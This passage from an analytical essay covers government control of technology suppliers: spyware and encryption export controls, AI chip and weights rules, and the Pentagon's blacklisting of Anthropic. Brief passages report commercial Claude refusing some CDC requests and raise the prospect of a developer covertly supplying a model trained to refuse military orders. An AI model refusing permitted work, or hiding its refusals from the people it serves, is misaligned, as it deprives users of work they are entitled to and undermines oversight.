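Israeli governments used this veto in their diplomacy. The New York Times reported in 2022 that countries including Mexico and Panama moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after obtaining NSO's Pegasus. Those votes may have shifted for other reasons, but Israel's refusals also followed its foreign policy. Fidler notes that Israel denied spyware licences to Ukraine and Estonia because of Russian pressure, not because of how either country would treat its journalists.

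In November 2021, weeks after the United States put NSO on the Entity List, Israel cut the list of countries where its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, according to Calcalist. It removed Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. A government that licenses every sale can evidently close most of a market within weeks. But the ministry that licenses these sales had approved the ones that caused the scandal, and the cut came years after researchers first reported abuse. The cut also did not cover Intellexa, whose Israeli founder had based the business abroad, and it gave buyers who lost access to NSO a reason to look for vendors like Intellexa.

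Israel gave up some diplomatic influence and some sales, but its intelligence agencies kept their tools. The licence served Israeli foreign policy well for years. It protected people whose phones were hacked by NSO's customers only if those people's interests happened to match Israel's.

### The Wassenaar and EU controls

Wassenaar's members added spyware to their common list in 2013, but struggled to define it in a way that covered vendors' products without also covering the work of people who defend computers. The entry covers systems that create, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections to extract data or take control. Security researchers objected that this description also fits tools they use to test networks by attacking them. In 2017 the members added notes exempting the reporting of software flaws and the response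 to cyberattacks, but did not expressly exempt testing tools. Fidler blames much of the controls' weakness on this long argument over definitions and on the US government's changes of position during it.

The European Union went further in 2021 with a new regulation on exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its catch-all clause lets a government require a licence for unlisted surveillance technology if the buyer may use it for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a risk has to report it. SIPRI found no reports that any government or company had triggered the clause in this way, and by October 2024 only five member states had used a related power to require licences for unlisted surveillance items.

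The regulation has at least produced better statistics. Bromley and Maletta, who wrote the SIPRI report, compiled these figures from the European Commission's publications:

| Year | Phone interception equipment | Network surveillance systems | Intrusion software systems | Refusals, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 10 | 7 | Not available |
| 2016 | 111 | 3 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 168 | 8 | 16 | 34 |
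| 2018 | 127 | 20 | 13 | Not available |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 (applications) | 216 | 16 | 20 | 37 |

Governments were willing to refuse some sales. In 2017, the only year with a breakdown by category, they licensed 16 exports of intrusion software systems and refused 13. If the two counts do not overlap, they refused 45 per cent of these exports, compared with 11 per cent for phone interception equipment. In 2019, licences in the three categories fell from 160 to 44 while refusals reached 81, but the data do not include the reasons.

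The 2022 row counts applications rather than licences, which exaggerates the jump. Only 14 member states supplied data that year. The totals may also miss a good deal of trade. Bromley and Maletta found two applications for digital forensics tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU supply them. They suggest that some products may fall outside the technical definition.

SIPRI identifies several reasons why even a well-run export control system has limited effect. Controls apply only when an item crosses a border, and EU members do not need a licence to send each other most spyware. The German vendor FinFisher reportedly moved some of its work to countries outside Wassenaar after the new controls were introduced. A vendor can also run the software on its own servers and give the customer access over the internet, and governments have not settled whether this counts as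 an export. A company that challenges a refusal in court may force officials to show how a particular sale would contribute to abuse, which is hard to prove for a tool that only gathers information.

Some of these gaps look fixable. Since 2015 Germany has also controlled technical support for surveillance tools already exported. Spyware soon fails without updates, so a government can stop it from working even years after the sale by blocking support. The EU has not copied the German rule. Moving abroad also has drawbacks for companies. One European maker of network surveillance systems told researchers that being under export control brought political and economic support from its government.

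SIPRI concludes that export controls and sanctions have produced significant results, whereas Fidler thinks export controls have largely failed to curb the spyware market. They disagree less than this suggests, because SIPRI's evidence of impact on vendors comes mainly from American blacklisting and sanctions. The licensing figures for Wassenaar and the EU record hundreds of refusals, but not whether the buyers went elsewhere. These controls followed reports that Western companies had equipped repressive governments during the Arab Spring of 2011, so they too came after harm. Member states have given up very little capability under them, since each government can still buy spyware for itself.

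### Encryption, which anyone could copy

Encryption software is the nearest precedent for the weights of an AI model because it needed neither a factory nor a supplier. Satellites, by contrast, are hard to reproduce, and even spyware needs its vendor's support.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the US government listed it as a munition. Companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys, but could sell products with 128-bit keys in the US. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys and about 3 × 10^38 128-bit keys. The government's codebreakers could try every possible 40-bit key, but not every 128-bit key.

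Others could soon break the 40-bit keys allowed for export as well. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. The government later allowed 56-bit keys, which take up to 65,536 times as many guesses. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

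Strong encryption had already spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly crossed the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case. The rules exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 foreign countries.

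That same year an appeals court panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, because it considered the source code protected speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became binding. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions and let companies export consumer products with strong encryption after a single technical review.

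American export controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. They did delay it for ordinary users abroad, who used whatever encryption came with their browser, and American intelligence agencies presumably benefited from that delay. Large companies obeyed the law because they had staff and assets in the United States, while volunteers who scanned printed source code could ignore it. The controls were in place before strong encryption became widespread, so they did not fail because they came too late.

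Some of the harm came later, because websites and browsers kept the weak export encryption settings long after anyone needed them. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many American and foreign sites into using them.

### The weights rule that never took effect

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chips worldwide and, for the first time, model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the weights control applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training took more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad.

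The rule did not cover models whose weights anyone could download. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model with published weights, so the threshold would have risen as published models advanced. For example, if a company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled.

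The encryption case suggests that this was sensible, since withholding what a foreigner can download achieves little. But it means that a Chinese company could have loosened an American control by publishing a better model. The number of training operations is also an imperfect guide, because a published model that took more training is not necessarily more capable.

The government never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. American companies and allied governments had protested against it. The formal repeal followed in November 2026 and deleted the control category for weights.

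The weights control therefore has no results to judge. It would have taken effect before any known theft of a frontier model had caused serious harm, and it might have made developers choose more carefully which foreign data centres they trusted with their weights. It would have done less to prevent theft, because thieves ignore licensing rules and developers already have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights from competitors.

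A new version could also be challenged in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections in case they do. The comparison with Bernstein's program may be imperfect, because a mathematician could read and discuss that program as text, and nobody reads a trillion numbers that way.

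### Why chips are easier to control

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Training such a model takes many thousands of specialised chips, so stealing one chip would not be enough to train it. The chips fill buildings and use as much electricity as a town.

Very few companies can make advanced chips, and all of them rely on American technology at some stage. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) describes how the United States uses this dependence. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over a chip made in Taiwan if the maker used American design software or equipment, even when no American company is involved in the sale. Foreign firms mostly comply because losing access to American suppliers and customers could ruin them. European satellite makers spent years trying to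 escape a similar rule by removing American parts, but a chipmaker would also have to replace its design software and factory machinery.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and has since both tightened and loosened the restrictions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to consider each one separately. Sellers had to accept independent testing, customer checks, volume limits and a 25 per cent tariff. Six days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of the next generation of chips to China for two years. The vote did not make the bill law, but the margin showed how little support the looser policy had in the committee.

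### Renting instead of buying

A company in China that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them in another country. The chips never crossed the Chinese border, so the existing controls did not apply in the same way. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved to close this gap with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

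Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so the rule would cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model in one place.

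A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting from several separate data centres, because the rule counts only linked ones together. Customers could also hide their identity behind networks of shell companies. The rule therefore requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips for their recommendation systems.

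The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. As with satellites after 1999, foreign customers outside China must accept extra paperwork or look for a supplier that does not need US permission, though at present they have few good alternatives.

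### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Users abroad do not need chips or weights if they can reach a model over the internet. Fidler pointed out in 2024 that American law did not treat cloud-based use of software as an export of software. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, however, treated access to Claude as an export. Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, the directive's rule about foreigners shut out Americans too (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

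With a hosted model, unlike with encryption, a government can still turn to a developer that is able to cut users off. Blocking users by country would be easier than blocking them by citizenship, though users could hide their location. Foreign companies can also train a cheaper model on a hosted model's answers, which transfers some of the capability without copying the weights.

Khawam argues that once a model's weights are published, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, because running a large model for many users still takes a lot of them.

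| How a foreign user gets the capability | American control in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buys advanced chips | Licence for China and many other destinations | Smuggling and resale |
| Rents chips in another country | Licence above the computing threshold | Hidden owners and split orders |
| Obtains the weights of a closed model | No dedicated category since the repeal | Theft and easy copying |
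| Uses a hosted American model | No general rule, only the June directive, since lifted | Nationality is hard to check |
| Downloads a published model | None on the published weights | Nobody can recall copies |

Downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind American ones, so an American control on weights could withhold a capability for about that long. That might be enough time to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, but it would not keep the capability exclusively American. Downloadable models also make chip controls less valuable, because a company needs far fewer chips to run an existing model than to train its own.

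Allies may need access to AI models to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the Trump administration's unpublished AI framework left it unclear whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments. A British or Japanese agency could hardly plan for access without being allowed to read the framework.

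### What the chip controls have achieved

The chip controls probably slowed Chinese developers, who have had to smuggle chips, rent them or use weaker ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe what these developers would have built with unlimited chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips.

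The first restrictions on chip exports came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and almost four years before the break-ins by AI models. Officials have had to keep revising the rules since then. Nvidia responded to the first version by designing slower chips for China that fell just within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later. Morrison Foerster describes the overall direction as clear despite the reversals. That direction has continued under a new president, although the terms on which China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip have changed.

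American companies bear much of the cost. By SemiAnalysis's count, customers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after the November rule. As long as chips are scarce, lost sales may hurt less than they did in the satellite industry, because another customer will usually buy a chip that China cannot. If supply catches up with demand, Chinese chipmakers could gain the customers that Nvidia turns away, and Washington would lose some of its control over everyone else's chips.

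None of this restrains American AI developers. Chip controls hold back their Chinese competitors but leave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic free to train whatever they like at home. A president worried about an American company's model would have to restrict the company's foreign customers and hope that it gave way, as Anthropic did in June.

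## Who decides how a government uses the capability

Governments restrict customers through export law, and suppliers can restrict them too, including their own governments. A use restriction is a contractual or technical limit that a supplier sets on what a customer may do with its product. Refusing to sell is simpler, because the government knows at once that it has to look elsewhere. A government that accepts a use restriction trains its staff on the product and makes plans that depend on it, and may find out only in a crisis how much the forbidden use mattered.

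### Control after delivery

A rifle maker's contract could forbid the police to fire on demonstrators, but the rifles would still fire if the police broke it. A company that sells a network service keeps far more control, because every use passes through its equipment. Control over software depends largely on whose computers run it.

| Product | Where it runs | What the supplier can do after delivery |
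|---|---|---|
| Rifle | In the user's hands | Refuse spare parts and new orders |
| Starlink | Through SpaceX's satellites | Cut off one terminal or a whole area at once |
| Cloud storage | In the supplier's data centres | Disable the customer's account |
| Commercial Claude | Through an online service | Block a user, or train the model to refuse some requests |
| Claude Gov, for national security users | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | Nothing to the installed copy, but Anthropic trains the next version |

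A model's training can restrict its use without anyone deciding to cut a customer off. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With Claude Gov, Anthropic's usage policy for the armed forces was purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what military users asked the model.

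### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian troops were soon using it to direct artillery and fly drones. The best-known dispute in autumn 2022 was over Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian drone boats approached the Russian fleet.

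Isaacson soon corrected this account. Coverage there had already been off, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", and that US sanctions on Crimea prevented him from providing service there without government approval.

The correction matters because declining to extend a service is close to refusing to sell, whereas cutting it off mid-operation takes away something troops are relying on. Reuters reported such a cutoff in July 2025. Its sources said that in late September 2022 Musk had ordered a shutdown of coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. Ukrainian military sources blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, so the Kherson shutdown remains disputed,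 unlike the Crimean refusal.

Musk had a serious reason for caution over Crimea, since he feared that an attack on the Russian fleet could lead to nuclear war. Ukraine struck the fleet's headquarters a year later without a nuclear response, though that does not prove the risk was negligible in 2022. Even if he judged the risk correctly, the objection to his decision holds, because neither Ukrainians nor Americans had chosen him to weigh it.

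The Pentagon, which had found no breach of contract by Musk, used its buying power instead. In June 2023 it announced a Starlink contract for Ukraine, which Bloomberg later valued at $23 million. Isaacson reports that SpaceX also agreed to give the US military control over a certain number of terminals. This moved some decisions about coverage from Musk to officials, but Ukraine had tens of thousands of terminals from other buyers and donors. SpaceX had also set its own limits on use, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had acted to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

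A supplier's home government can also use the supplier's control as a bargaining tool. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators seeking access to Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk denied the report, and in March he promised never to turn off Ukraine's terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX's control over terminals helped Ukraine. The company and the Ukrainian government limited service in Ukraine to registered terminals, because Russian forces had been using Starlink on attack drones.

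### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used. It said it had not looked at the unit's files and had relied on its own business records, including records of the unit's storage use in the Netherlands.

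Microsoft had announced in May that an earlier review found no evidence of misuse, so it evidently relied on journalists to uncover it. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its part in it.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, which its commercial terms did not. The Pentagon terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

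In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, such as assembling a detailed picture of a person from scattered records. On weapons he argued more narrowly that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

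In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The two sides also fell out over a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

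Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period.

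A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the department.

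The formal paperwork came later. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon gave its staff and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

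### Two laws, two courts

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Hegseth used both the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and an older law, now section 3252 of the military code, which Congress drew up in 2010 to protect defence systems from hostile attack. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

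| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the exclusion, 8 April |
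| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in early December 2026 | Set aside, though appeals could follow | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked the section 3252 designation and both announcements of 27 February, but left the Pentagon free to lawfully choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. The judges also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

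Lin answered that question for installed copies in her final ruling. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that it distrusted the company largely because the company had criticised it in public. She held that all three measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they were imposed.

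On 3 September Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He could say so because Lin's ruling did not cover the 2018 Act.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion three weeks later. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas's majority opinion accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but found them irrelevant, because the Act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

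The two courts were describing different kinds of control. Lin was right that Anthropic could not disable Claude during a battle, though a customer who needs new versions does depend on the developer's choices over months and years, as the majority said. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it and could keep the old one while looking for another supplier. The majority's concern would also apply to every company that trains models for the armed forces.

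Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought that "manipulate", in a list beside words such as "sabotage", meant deliberate deception and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

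The courts also disagreed about motive. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, regardless of what Anthropic had said in public. The meeting of 24 February supports this finding, because Hegseth named the term and the penalty two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin's account better explains why the measures were so broad. A dispute over one contract did not require the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, or a defence contractor to stop using it for unrelated work.

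On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

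### Elected officials and private conscience

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. His rhetoric reflects a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president, Congress can forbid a weapon, and courts can stop unlawful surveillance, but the public has no such control over a company's usage policy. A commander who relies on a dozen suppliers also cannot check each one's rules before acting. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, the company would have been deciding whether to grant the exception during an emergency.

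This argument holds only if the law already sets adequate limits. Amodei argued that it does not do so for surveillance, because Congress wrote the rules when agencies could not analyse as much data as they can now. The executive also interprets many of those rules itself, often in secret. "All lawful uses" can therefore mean any use the government's own lawyers approve, at least until a court disagrees.

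Anthropic's case rests on the ordinary freedom to refuse work. A printer can turn down a pamphlet and an engineering firm can decline to build a prison without governing anyone. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, knew more than its customer about how the model fails, and offered to help the customer leave. Former heads of the US armed services filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google.

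A firm's freedom to restrict how a government uses its product is easier to defend when the government has another supplier. In 2022 Ukrainian troops had no substitute for Starlink, so Musk's refusal determined what they could attempt near Crimea. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers and used them. The form of the restriction also matters, because a published ban on a category of use lets a government plan ahead, whereas a decision about a single attack gives a private person a share in command. Anthropic's two limits were mostly published bans, though having the government telephone to ask for exceptions would have made them more like case-by-case decisions.

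### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000 or both, and a court can order the company to comply. The Pentagon uses these priority orders routinely, usually with suppliers that want the work. The Act also lets the government collect information from companies, and in 2023 President Biden used that power in an executive order requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

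Hegseth would have had a plausible case for ordering the existing version of Claude Gov, because the model was already running on military systems and the order would have removed only a contractual limit. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the beginning. The government could have replied that the phrase covers only matters such as price and delivery, or it could have rewritten the rule. The courts have not settled the question for AI.

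Forcing Anthropic to change a model would be harder. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model retrained to do what the current one refuses to do is arguably a new product. In 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order ventilators from General Motors, which normally makes cars, but the company was already preparing to build them.

A closer comparison is a 2016 case under a different law, in which the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the government could not force it to write code. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the objection remains untested.

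Even a clear legal victory might not have helped the government much. Anthropic's engineers would have been training the new model against their employer's wishes, and testers cannot reliably find every fault in a model. A government that distrusts a developer has little reason to want a model made that way. The threat also contradicted the designation, because the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. Lin took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

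### Coercion by blacklist

The blacklist failed to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, but it had more effect on which companies supplied the Pentagon. By 10 September, about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon could have changed suppliers by letting the contract end, as Lin and Anthropic both accepted. The blacklist also served as a warning to other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, but this does not show that any company has dropped a restriction out of fear.

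Hegseth acted before any known harm to a military operation, which is unusual among government attempts to control powerful firms. Acting early is normally an advantage, but here it also meant that the Pentagon was punishing a company for what it might do, based on a short memorandum whose central technical claim the government later abandoned.

The exclusion has lasted nine months, and Anthropic cannot escape it by restructuring or moving abroad, but a new defence secretary could lift it or the full D.C. Circuit could overturn it. The exclusion's wider commercial effect has been much weaker. Anthropic told the court that the original measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. The March injunction removed most of that pressure, and investors still bought shares in the company's stock market debut in November.

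It is harder to judge how much the change weakened the state's own capability. Michael said it had "been great", that some users preferred ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon gained by becoming less dependent on any single developer, but it gave up a model that other parts of the government still wanted. In April, while the exclusion was in force, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos.

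The blacklist may also make suppliers less candid. Anthropic's restrictions were in its contract, where officials could read them and decide whether to buy. A developer that wants to avoid being blacklisted could sign the "all lawful uses" clause but still supply a model trained to refuse certain orders. The armed forces might not find out until they gave such an order.

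## Nationalisation and partial public ownership

A government that owned an AI developer would not have to negotiate its terms of use. In the months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, American politicians and writers on both left and right proposed some form of public ownership. "Nationalisation" can mean at least four different things:

- Taking the whole firm: the state acquires the assets and the debts, and private ownership ends.
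- Taking only the governing powers: the state takes over territory, courts or troops, and the firm survives as a business or as a shell that pays its shareholders.
- Temporary control: the state runs the firm during a war or emergency, then hands it back to its owners.
- A minority stake or board seat: the state owns part of the firm or has a voice on its board, and the managers stay in charge.

### The VOC, a bankrupt company

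The Dutch state took over the whole of the VOC, though sources date this differently. According to van Rinsum, the company ceased to exist in 1796, whereas *The East Indies* says that its charter lapsed on 31 December 1799. Both dates are defensible, because the government replaced the directors with its own committee on 1 March 1796, but the company remained a legal entity until the charter ran out. The archivist Colenbrander lists the committee's papers from 1796 to 1800 in *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité*.

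The VOC lost many ships and cargoes in a war with Britain between 1780 and 1784, and it never recovered. In January 1795 a French army overthrew the Dutch Republic, and the new Batavian Republic had to decide what to do with the nearly bankrupt company. The shareholders had little left to sell because the company's debts had used up their capital.

The state inherited those debts, which exceeded 100 million guilders. In *Geschiedkundige gedenkstukken en aanmerkingen over het bestuur van Holland*, Louis Bonaparte, who became king of Holland in 1806, recorded a budget that still included about 2.5 million guilders of overdue interest on loans raised for the company. The new committee could not afford to equip ships, so it gave up the fleet and moved goods on neutral vessels through a Danish firm.

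The state also inherited less territory than the company had held. The exiled Dutch ruler, William V, had asked the VOC's governors to admit British forces, which helped Britain take more than half of the Dutch possessions in the East. On Java, which stayed Dutch, the company's old officials remained in office and blocked reform. As late as November 1802, the government was appointing a commission to work out how to govern the colony and trade with it.

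### The East India Company in 1858

Britain took the East India Company's governing powers after the rebellion of 1857. That May, Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army rebelled at Meerut, near Delhi, and the revolt spread across much of northern India. British forces needed more than a year to suppress it. In August 1858 Parliament passed the Government of India Act, which transferred the Company's territories, army and treaties to the Crown. A cabinet minister, the Secretary of State for India, replaced the Company's directors and the Board of Control.

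Parliament set the terms for the East India Company's shareholders in 1833, when the Company stopped trading. They received 10.5 per cent a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, and Parliament could buy them out from 1874 at twice the stock's face value, or £12 million. Parliament bought them out that year, and the Company, by then only a shell, ceased to exist. Indian taxpayers paid the dividend and most of the cost of suppressing the 1857 rebellion.

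The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior Company official, drafted its petition against the takeover. He argued that ministers shared the blame for the rebellion because they had supervised the Company's government of India for decades. He also feared that India would become a prize in party politics. Mill had an interest in preserving the Company, but he was right that ministers shared the blame.

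The Crown also had more trouble taking over the Company's soldiers than its forts. It assumed that the Company's European troops would transfer to its service, but many objected that nobody had asked them or offered the usual payment for enlisting. In 1859 about 10,000 of them took their discharge instead.

### Hudson's Bay, a negotiated sale

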